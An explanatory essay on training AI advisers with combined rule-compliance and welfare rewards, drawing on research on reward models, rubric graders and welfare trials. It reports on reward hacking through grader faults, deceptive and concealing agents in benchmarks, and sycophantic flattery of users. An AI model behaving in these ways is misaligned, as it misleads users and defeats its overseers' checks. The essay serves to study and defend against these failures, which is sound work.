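# Training AI advisers on rule compliance and welfare outcomes together

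## What the two scores are and why anyone would combine them

Many people now ask AI chatbots personal and ethical questions, such as whether to leave a job, how to treat a difficult parent, or whether to admit to something they did. Chatbots run on language models, which write text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. Developers shape a model's advice by scoring its answers during training and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

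Developers can score an AI adviser's advice in two ways. A rule grade (R) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the advice follows stated rules of honesty, fairness or rights. A welfare score (W) is a number for how well people fare after the advice, which developers either measure later or have another model predict. A training reward that depends on both is called a hybrid signal. The main worry is that training on W may gradually make the model less compliant with the rules that R grades.

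Both scores draw on old ideas in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge a choice by its outcomes, and W is a measure of that kind. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong whatever good they do. R is closer to this view, though a developer can use it without being a deontologist.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user writes that publishers have rejected her novel many times, and asks whether the book is still worth quitting her job for. The model might give any of four answers.

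| Answer | Content | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | The book will very probably never support her; she should keep the job | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B, truth with a plan | The same verdict, with a way to go on revising and submitting while employed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C, half-truth | Accurate praise for the prose; silence on the worst fact, the poor odds of living off the book | 0.70 | 0.80 |
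| D, comforting lie | The book is ready and success is close | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The pass mark for the rule grade is 0.8, so A and B pass while C and D fail. All these numbers are invented, chosen so that welfare rises at every step as rule compliance falls. In real cases, the honest answer is often also the one that serves the user best, and then the method of combining the scores hardly matters.

One might also doubt the 0.95 for the lie. D could well score highest on a questionnaire a week later, and could score lowest on one two years later, with her savings gone. The example requires only that W, however the developer obtains it, is sometimes higher for an answer that breaks a rule.

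### How reward changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains training by reward with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many trials, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the user's message and the action is the whole answer, which usually receives a single reward.

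In each round of training, the software takes a message from a large stock and has the model write several answers to it. A scorer gives each answer a number. The software then changes the model's internal parameters slightly, so that answers with high numbers become more probable and answers with low numbers less so, and moves on to other messages. The update doesn't use the reasons behind a number. If the reward is W alone, the lie scored 0.95 becomes more probable relative to the plan scored 0.60, by the same amount whether the 0.95 came from a happier novelist or a fault in the scorer.

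Faulty scores are common enough that developers usually tie the model to its starting point. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving its answer probabilities away from that copy's. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for it: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. With the penalty, training aims at

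$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is the message, y the answer, r the reward, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. In words, the policy earns the average reward of its answers minus a charge for drift, and the charge rises when the policy makes likelier an answer to which the reference model gave a low probability. The developer sets β. As Lambert explains, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, and a smaller one leaves more room to chase reward.

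Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the optimum as the reference model tilted towards high-reward answers, with each answer's new probability proportional to its old one multiplied by e raised to the power r/β. In the novelist's case, suppose the reference model gives A and B 40% each, C 15% and D 5% (these numbers are also invented), and the reward is W alone. With β at 0.5, the lie's share rises from 5% to about 10%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 51%, and the half-truth's share is 34%. So the penalty limits how far the model moves towards the lie, but it cannot reverse the direction while W is the only reward. The penalty preserves the reference model's habits, good or bad, whether or not they are honest.

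The penalty may have less effect in practice than this sum suggests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which another language model judged the answers and supplied the reward. The researchers trained one policy without the penalty and others with it, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and had a stronger judge rate the results. Reward hacking, meaning high scores earned through the scorer's faults, was similar at every strength. The experiment covered only one base model and one judge, and it collected ratings of answers, with no data on anyone's later welfare. Still, it gives some reason not to rely on the KL penalty as the sole protection against a bad score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent developers leave the penalty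 out altogether.

### What outcomes cannot settle

Even if the point of giving advice is people's welfare, training an AI adviser only on a good measure of welfare may not be enough, because a duty may not depend on how things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the familiar deontological view that some choices are forbidden however good their consequences. A stock example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Deontologists accept that more people would survive but deny that this justifies the killing.

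The same is true, less dramatically, of the novelist. If a large and careful study showed that people who receive comforting lies about their work are happier years later, a deontologist could accept every figure in it and still hold that the lie was wrong, because in their view the duty not to lie doesn't depend on whether lying makes people happier. For the same reason, the opposite result wouldn't support the duty.

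Consequentialists read the same study differently. Some judge general rules by their effects, and single acts only by whether they fit the best rules. For them, the study is evidence about the rule against lying, and enough such evidence could overturn it. So whether W is relevant to the rule depends on what one already believes makes rules binding, which a bigger study would not settle.

Scoring compliance also requires deciding what counts as breaking the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A white lie meant kindly fits this definition, so the comforting answer D is a lie even if it does no harm. The half-truth C contains no false statement. It resembles a case in which John asks his girlfriend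 Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Most philosophers would call that misleading but not lying, though some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as a lie. A rule that forbids only lies would allow C. The 0.70 in the table is based on a wider rule against misleading people and a grader that treats omission as a lesser breach than falsehood.

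### What rules leave open

Rules alone present a different problem, because most of them permit many answers. An adviser can tell the novelist the truth and stop there, or tell her the truth and help her plan the next year, and both answers satisfy the duty not to deceive her. Deontologists accept this because their theories contain permissions as well as prohibitions, and require each person to obey the norms but not to maximize compliance with them. Training on R alone does maximize compliance. It would favour the blunt truth, with a rule grade of 0.95, over the truth with a plan, at 0.90, even though the blunt truth leaves her worst off of all four answers.

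Permitted answers can also do harm slowly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and a grader that scores one reply at a time will never penalize them. A later outcome, such as whether the user regrets the time lost, could reveal the damage. The researchers want developers to combine training on such delayed outcomes with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement. This amounts to an argument for a hybrid signal that starts from concern for welfare.

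### A division of labour

The obvious way to combine the two scores is to use rule compliance to filter the answers and welfare to rank those that remain. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) describes this as a two-step choice. The system first discards every candidate that violates an active constraint, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest value on softer preferences. For the novelist, the half-truth and the lie fail the pass mark of 0.8 on R. Of the two answers left, the truth with a plan (B) scores 0.60 on W and the blunt truth (A) scores 0.40, so the procedure selects B. Maximizing R alone would have selected A, and maximizing W alone would have selected D.

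They chose this order because a gain in one place should not make up for a breach in another. For example, a false answer does not become acceptable because it is reassuring. When no candidate passes the first step, or when it is unclear which constraints apply, they would have the system ask a question, admit uncertainty or decline. They concede that constraints drawn too broadly will make a system refuse harmless requests. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it offers an argument for the design but no evidence about how a trained model would behave under it.

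A developer could instead add the scores together with weights. The choice between adding and filtering matters because a total doesn't show the separate scores. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that two answers with different ratings for helpfulness and harm can have the same total.

Consequentialists and deontologists will both have some doubts about the filter. To begin with, consequentialists will worry that it will sometimes discard the answer that would have done the most good, leaving people worse off for the sake of a rule. Deontologists will first question whether training should treat rule-keeping as a quantity to raise on average, since they think a duty must be obeyed every time.

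### Erosion, and where the evidence comes from

Apart from the philosophical doubts, the filter may fail under training. Erosion here means that training with the welfare score causes more true rule violations than the same training without it.

Erosion in that definition is measured against a model given the same training without the welfare score, not against the starting model. Suppose a model breaks the honesty rule in 20 of every 100 answers before training, in 2 after training on the rule grade alone, and in 9 after the same training with the welfare score added. The hybrid model is much better than the starting model, but there is still erosion of 7 answers in 100. Conversely, if violations rise during hybrid training but rise by the same amount without the welfare score, there is no erosion. The definition includes the word "true" because a grader makes mistakes, and a model can keep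 its average R high while breaking the rule more often in ways the grader accepts.

No developer is known to have published a training run that checked rule compliance first and then rewarded measured well-being. Anderson and colleagues make the broader claim that existing alignment agendas do not make long-run well-being a target of this stage of training. The evidence on erosion therefore comes from similar cases, among them chatbots whose developers rewarded them for users' immediate reactions. Those reactions don't measure long-run well-being, so the findings may apply only in part to training that rewards it.

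In *MoralReason* (2025), researchers rewarded a language model for reasoning in line with one ethical framework, then tested it on moral decisions unlike those in its training. Rewarding utilitarian reasoning, the best-known consequentialist kind, raised the model's utilitarian score by 0.757, to 0.964, while its deontological score ended at 0.014 and its virtue ethics score at 0.022. The two low scores need careful interpretation because the three scores add up to 1, as do those of the model trained towards deontology (0.657, 0.265 and 0.079), within rounding. This suggests that the scores are shares of a fixed total. If so, a gain for one framework had to come out of the others. The researchers also rewarded agreement with a theory, without measuring anyone's welfare or applying a rule check. The experiment shows that rewarding one moral outlook can move a model almost entirely onto it,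 but leaves open whether a welfare score would do the same to a model that must first pass a test of honesty.

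## Writing and testing the rule grade

A rule such as "be honest with the user" is too vague to score directly. Developers break it into a rubric, a list of short statements about an answer, called criteria. A language model, called the grader or judge, checks whether each criterion is true, and developers combine the results into one number.

A very small rubric for the novelist could have three criteria. With invented weights and scores, it gives the rule grades (R) from the earlier table:

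| Criterion | Weight | A, blunt truth | B, truth with a plan | C, half-truth | D, comforting lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing the adviser has reason to think false | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out no fact that matters to her decision | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the decision to her | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rule grade** | | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A loses a little on the last criterion for telling her to keep the job, and B loses more for also planning her year. The weights are moral judgements. If the developer moved 0.15 of the weight from omission to falsehood, the half-truth would score 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.8, and the other three grades would stay the same.

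### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built a reward of this kind. The company wanted a chatbot that would refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. Human ratings had proved an awkward way to teach this. Some raters, for example, favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which was no use to people elsewhere, and fixing such a problem often meant collecting ratings again.

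The researchers wrote simple yes-or-no statements, which they call propositions, for example that the answer contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user's request. A language model reads the conversation and answers yes or no to each proposition, and the software records the probability the model gives to "yes".

Rules then rank the combinations as ideal, less good or unacceptable, depending on the request. A refusal is ideal when someone asks for malicious code and unacceptable when someone asks how to steal a base in baseball. (A comparison model trained on human ratings did refuse the baseball question.)

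To turn these rankings into a reward, the researchers generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and an answer containing the forbidden material. They then added a rule score to the score from an existing reward model, which measured only helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

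Here p is the prompt, c the answer and R_rm the helpfulness score. Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that a proposition is true, and each w is its weight. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the total reward rank the answers as the rules do. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, it charges a loss of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

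The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the novelist's comforting lie 2 points and the truth with a plan 1 point. The rule score must favour the truth by at least 2 points to bring the loss to zero. Fitting therefore makes the rules strong enough to outweigh the helpfulness scores in the example answers, but a higher helpfulness score in a later answer could still outweigh the rules.

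Researchers on the team then rated answers from three trained models without knowing which model had written which:

| Training reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is an average of the other two columns that falls sharply when either is low. The rule-based model scored higher on F1 than the human-feedback model, 97.1 to 91.7, because it refused far fewer harmless requests, though it was slightly less safe. These figures measure the trained models' behaviour, not the grader's accuracy.

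OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. The experiment shows that a rule score can work alongside another reward, though that reward was for helpfulness, not anyone's later welfare. The propositions used in the experiment were also easy to judge, such as whether an answer contains an apology. Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with subjective tasks, and it is harder to determine whether an answer misleads someone.

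### Rubric training since then

Newer methods often have a language model write a separate rubric for each prompt, and some revise the criteria during training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for several production models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, although the companies only partly document these practices.

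The survey also compares ways of combining criteria. A developer can have the judge check each criterion separately and take a weighted average, or show it the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The overall score takes less computation and can reflect how the criteria interact, but it is harder to trace to any one of them. Separate checks seem worth the extra computation for a rule grade, since a developer who sees R fall will want to know which rule the model is breaking.

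In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) with a rubric for each task. For one model, the average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% under a coarser reward based on a few fixed rules. Detailed criteria can evidently help. But ordinary code could check nearly all the criteria used here, such as whether the agent had called a required tool, and few rules about personal advice are that easy to check.

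Rubrics written by language models can also have gaps. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer earned full marks because the rubric checked only the capital. To make such gaps easier to find, they want each criterion to check one thing, contain the facts needed to judge it, and not overlap with the others. The criterion "The answer is honest and complete" would need to be split in two, and the part on completeness would need to list what a complete answer contains.

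### Honesty and what the model knew

An honesty grader needs the relevant facts, and it also needs to know which of them the adviser had. An adviser that repeats a false figure in good faith has made a mistake, but has not lied. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, therefore gives its judge both the true situation and the part of it that the agent could see. The judge may call an answer deceptive only if all five of these conditions hold:

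- The true facts are verifiable.
- The agent received the relevant ones.
- The answer conflicts with an important fact.
- The conflict could mislead the recipient in a later decision.
- Ordinary error, tool failure and honest disclosure do not explain the case.

In the novelist's case, the grader would need reliable information about how few novels earn their authors a living, and some evidence that the adviser had that information. One possible check is to ask the same model about the odds in a conversation where the user has no personal stake in the answer.

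A grader can also report a lie that the agent never told. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) guards against this by counting a lie only when the judge quotes text that matches something the agent wrote. This works for false statements but not for omissions, because there is no text to quote.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much harder omissions are to catch than other errors. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable for catching omissions.

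Models did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even so, the method that caught the most omissions found them in only 36.9% of the affected notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones. An advice grader may well do worse, because someone has to decide which facts the novelist needs, whereas a consultation transcript shows what the doctor and patient said.

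Leaving out signs of doubt can also mislead. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a judge read notes that an AI system had written for later use, some of which stated hearsay as fact. The judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a human had marked as misleading, because it checked whether the main claim was still there and overlooked the missing doubt.

Judges can also be too strict about omission. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the judge sometimes marked an answer down for leaving out known details, even though the answer contained everything the user needed. *AgentDecept* (2026) sensibly counts silence as concealment only when the agent knew an important fact and omitting it would reasonably leave the user with a false understanding. By this test, the half-truth is concealment if the adviser knows the odds, because praise alone could leave the novelist thinking that the book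 might support her.

### Fairness between two requests

Unfair advice can look reasonable when read on its own. For example, the adviser might tell a man to ask for a large raise and tell a woman with the same record to wait a year. A fairness grader needs both answers to detect the unequal treatment.

Researchers usually create such pairs by changing only one detail about the person in the request. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses a fixed request for professional advice and varies only the stated age, gender and nationality. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) has 2,582 pairs that differ in race or gender. Where the difference should not matter, the two answers may use different names and pronouns but should give the same advice, in the same depth and tone, and assume the same level of ability.

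The dataset allows for pairs whose answers should differ, for example because the detail changes a health risk or because the user asks about a resource that differs between groups. A grader that penalized every difference would push the adviser towards worse medical advice, so before grading begins, someone has to label each pair by whether its answers should differ.

Some differences are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency care, measures how much answers vary between identical runs to tell whether changing the patient's gender adds to that variation. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that a name that suggests race also suggests social class and may be more or less familiar, so a difference in answers between two names may not be due to race alone.

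This makes fairness awkward to include in R, which is assigned to a single answer. The developer has to generate a second answer for comparison, then decide whether to lower the grade of one or both. Lowering only the less generous answer's grade assumes that the other answer was right.

### People outside the conversation

Advice can also wrong someone outside the conversation. Suppose a user fears that her brother has started drinking again, and asks how to read his messages. An answer that explains how may be truthful, and she may feel better for it, but it ignores his privacy. A rights grader has to check who else the advice affects, what they are entitled to, and whether the user has described them fairly. It has only her description, so it may need criteria that don't depend on it, such as whether the answer helps her get into someone else's account without permission.

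*Trilemma* (2026), which studies AI agents that have to keep a secret, may be the closest published case. Agents acting for Alice and Carol argue for a particular option while withholding the real reason, a confidential "no-Bob preference". A judge reads the whole record, including calendars and earlier messages, and looks for deception in the form of false claims or misdirection, where an agent gives a reason other than its real one. If the judge finds either, another judge checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that it knew it was being deceptive.

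This judge grades honesty, not whether anyone has wronged Bob. But the setting shows why a rights grader needs more context than the last message, and how a duty to keep a secret can conflict with a duty not to mislead.

### Choices for the developer

The developer must first decide whether to score each criterion as a yes or no or on a scale. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and they see written descriptions of several levels as a middle option. A yes or no suits a criterion like "makes no false statement", while "leaves the decision to her" probably needs a scale.

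Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote will repeat any bias they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), every judge passed too many responses as understandable and too few of the same responses as using the knowledge provided. One judge passed 90.3% as understandable, compared with 68.1% in the human labels.

The developer also has to choose which criteria are essential. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that contains a lie but meets the other nine scores 0.9. To prevent this, Loye and colleagues mark some criteria as non-negotiable. An agent that breaks one receives a penalty score for that whole area of behaviour, such as its use of tools, but the other areas still count towards the total. A gate would be stricter, cancelling the entire welfare score if the answer failed one essential criterion.

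Rules sometimes conflict, as honesty and confidentiality do in *Trilemma*. Mu and colleagues avoid some conflicts by sorting requests first, so that each type has its own ranking of answers. An adviser's rules could similarly allow it to decline to reveal a secret but forbid it to invent a cover story. Without such a provision, the weights will determine how the conflict is resolved, perhaps in a way nobody intended.

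When graders are unsure, the criterion may be unclear. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, judges disagreed most on criteria that an independent expert audit had found under-specified, and the researchers sent these back to experts for revision. Clearer wording can raise agreement considerably. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details, agreement was barely above chance, at 0.18, where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.66 with written instructions, though the pair of models and the set of details had also changed.

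Some answers will remain doubtful even under a clear criterion. The developer can use the grader's probability as a partial score, send the answer to a person, or count doubt as failure. For an essential criterion, counting doubt as failure seems safest, but it will reject more good advice.

### Counting false passes and false failures

To test a grader, experts label a set of answers and the developer compares their labels with the grader's grades. A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error: false passes, where the grader accepts advice that breaks a rule, and false failures, where it rejects sound advice.

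*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports the full comparison for a judge that marked answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. The table sets it beside an invented grader that makes the same total number of errors, but with the two kinds swapped:

| Share of all answers | Legal grader | Invented grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and the grader passes it | 61.2% | 71.1% |
| Sound, but the grader fails it (false failure) | 10.8% | 0.9% |
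| Faulty, and the grader fails it | 27.1% | 17.2% |
| Faulty, but the grader passes it (false pass) | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| **Agreement with human labels** | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| **Faulty answers that pass** | 3.2% | 38.6% |

Both graders agree with the human labels 88.3% of the time. But of the 28% of answers that humans judged faulty, the legal grader passes about one in 31, while the invented grader passes well over a third. This difference matters greatly for training an adviser because false failures waste good answers and may make the model too cautious, whereas false passes reward it for breaking the rule, and it can learn to exploit them.

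Accuracy is even less informative when violations are rare. If 1% of answers contain a lie, a grader that passes everything is 99% accurate. A random sample of 500 answers would contain about five lies, too few to estimate the false-pass rate reliably. The developer should therefore add more violations to the test set.

Average accuracy across criteria can also hide low accuracy on individual ones. Mu and colleagues' best grader averaged 93.6% accuracy across its propositions, with 99.6% on threatening language but only 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied with the request. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false passes and false failures for each checklist item, measured against trusted labels.

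Those labels are needed even when raters agree. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that an LLM judge can score well on standard measures of agreement and still lead researchers to find differences between systems where none exist. The paper recommends using a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge's scores.

Reading individual false passes can show how to repair the criteria. Shan and Shao describe a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that sorted such errors into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, as a grader would if it accepted "writing is a hard road" as a warning that the novelist's book would probably never support her. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a loose match of topic.

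Developers can also look for false passes before training begins. In *PReMISE* (2026), an attacking model writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a separate model that doesn't see the scores checks whether they defeat it. Yang and colleagues then repair the rubric after each successful attack, for up to seven rounds. Averaged across nine test sets, their rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety, so they are weak evidence of how well the same repairs would work for personal advice.

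## Turning what happened to people into a welfare score

A grader can assign R as soon as the adviser has written its answer. W isn't available until later, because it depends on what happens to the user afterwards. Someone must decide what to ask her, when to ask and what to compare her reply with. These decisions can change which advice scores best.

### Which outcome, and whose

Psychologists have standard questionnaires for well-being. In the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to ideal or that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. The total measures how they judge their life as a whole. The PERMA Profiler has 23 questions, answered from 0 to 10. Its name stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and its questions include how often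 people become absorbed in what they are doing and whether they feel loved. The novelist could score high on meaning and low on positive emotion in the same week, so a developer who wants one number has to decide how much each part counts.

Anderson and colleagues recommend both questionnaires for evaluating whole studies, alongside outcomes specific to the decision. Neither was meant for judging a single piece of advice. For the novelist, the specific outcomes might be whether she regrets her choice or whether she has finished another draft. These should respond more to advice than the questionnaire scores do, but choosing one means taking a view about what matters in her life. If W is progress towards living off her writing, an adviser that leads her to give up that goal will score badly even if she is happier without it.

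*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which students, and then a larger online sample, spent four days on career reflection exercises, either in conversation with an AI system or in a plain journaling interface. Those who talked with the AI ended the programme less committed to their career plans. The conversations may have undermined good plans or exposed bad ones. A developer who wanted to use commitment as W would have to decide which before training, because the reward has to go either up or down when commitment falls.

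The advice may also affect people other than the user. If the novelist quits her job, her husband may have to pay the mortgage alone, and a questionnaire sent to her will not record how he feels. Anderson and colleagues suggest handling harm to others through constraints, which in effect moves other people's interests out of W and into R.

### When to ask, and what to compare

The timing of the follow-up can change the welfare score. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk with AI models for a month and varied how strongly the models sought a relationship with them. Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood for a while, but brought no benefit on scales of loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general well-being at the end of the month. A developer who measured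 mood after each session would therefore have rewarded relationship-seeking that the month-end results gave no reason to reward. However, a longer wait makes the AI's effect harder to isolate, because more unrelated things happen to people in a month than in an hour.

A score also needs something to compare it with, because people tend to ask for advice when things are going badly, and many will feel better two weeks later whatever the adviser tells them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, had 51% fewer symptoms on average by the end of the trial. Some of that improvement may be ordinary recovery. The chatbot's effect is how much more its users improved than the control group did.

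### A trial of ordinary advice

Most people who want personal advice from AI use a general chatbot. The most direct evidence on what happens to them afterwards comes from Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. In July 2025, 2,302 adults in the UK filled in questionnaires and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers assigned them at random to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, called for concrete steps and used personal details about the user. The ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

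The researchers had to construct something very similar to W. They gave people ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and other topics. They then reduced the results to one score using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what several measures have in common.

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. But the advice groups' well-being did not benefit. Immediately after the conversation, they scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval: 0.15 to 0.03 lower). By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval: 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with none, though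 scores after both kinds had returned roughly to their starting levels.

Simpler measures would have made the advice look much more beneficial. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, but the gap was just as large in the hobby group. By the second session, well-being had also risen 0.11 more among followers than among non-followers, but in the hobby group the difference was 0.17. The researchers point out that people who were already prepared to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. If so, a developer who rewarded answers that users followed and felt better after would be rewarding the adviser partly for having users who were already motivated.

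Of the three variations in the instructions, only personal details affected well-being at follow-up. They raised it by 0.05 compared with advice without them, which brought those groups level with the hobby group. A safety filter replaced the few answers it flagged as harmful, so the trial mostly compared sound advice with other sound advice. Bad advice, or months of conversation, could have larger effects.

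### How small the signal may be

Suppose one of two answers leaves people better off by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people's scores vary). Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who had discussed emotional matters with AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, a difference of about this size. If each answer goes to a different person and scores follow a normal distribution, the person with the better answer will later report the higher score 51.7% of the time. A training label based on that comparison would therefore be barely more accurate than a coin toss.

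An experiment can detect such a difference by averaging over many people. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

Adjusting for how people scored before the advice might halve this number, but that would still be the number for a single comparison between two answers. Training can do somewhat better by pooling weak evidence. If frankness helps a little in thousands of different conversations, the model may learn to be frank even though no single outcome clearly shows the benefit.

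Even then, developers have to work out how much each answer contributed to the outcome, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. The novelist may exchange 30 messages with the adviser over several weeks. A regret score two months later doesn't show which answer mattered, or whether her regret is due to an illness that used up her savings. The crudest solution is to give every answer in the conversation the final score and rely on luck averaging out over many conversations. Until it does, the model is penalized for good answers in conversations that ended badly. As Anderson and colleagues explain, feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the wait grows, and training tends to follow more plentiful signals instead, such as engagement. Rescaling the scores during training can also amplify their noise.

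Another obstacle is that the usual training procedure compares several answers to the same message, but the novelist can experience the consequences of only one. At most one answer in each group can therefore have a measured W, and a model has to predict W for the others.

Averaging removes luck but not bias. If flattered users fill in questionnaires more cheerfully without being any better off, their average score will be inflated however many people reply, and a model trained on W will learn to flatter. When the true effect of good advice is small, even a modest bias could outweigh it.

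The signal may sometimes be stronger than this. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms and so had more room to improve. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that the Flourish app supported students' positive mood in a randomized trial at several institutions. But both are specialized products, and their results provide little evidence about how much two sensible replies from a general adviser would differ in their effects.

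### Where approval and welfare come apart

Developers do have plenty of data on what users think of the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible result of following that signal, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much. The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

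In the study closest to real use, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. For some, the model endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved. Afterwards, the participants rated the model and their own part in the conflict on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Estimated effect of the sycophantic model, in points |
|---|---|
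| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

The sycophantic model did better on every measure of approval but made people less willing to apologize or change their behaviour. The effects on both judgements of the conflict were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice and 50% after sycophantic advice. Telling readers that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence on them.

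These experiments measured intentions on the day and did not track anyone's later well-being. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The comparison also lacked a neutral adviser, so we can't tell the effect of endorsement from that of criticism. But participants gave higher approval to the advice that left them less willing to make amends, and the person who never received an apology did not rate the advice. A developer who used approval as W would probably push the adviser towards answers like the half-truth and the comforting lie.

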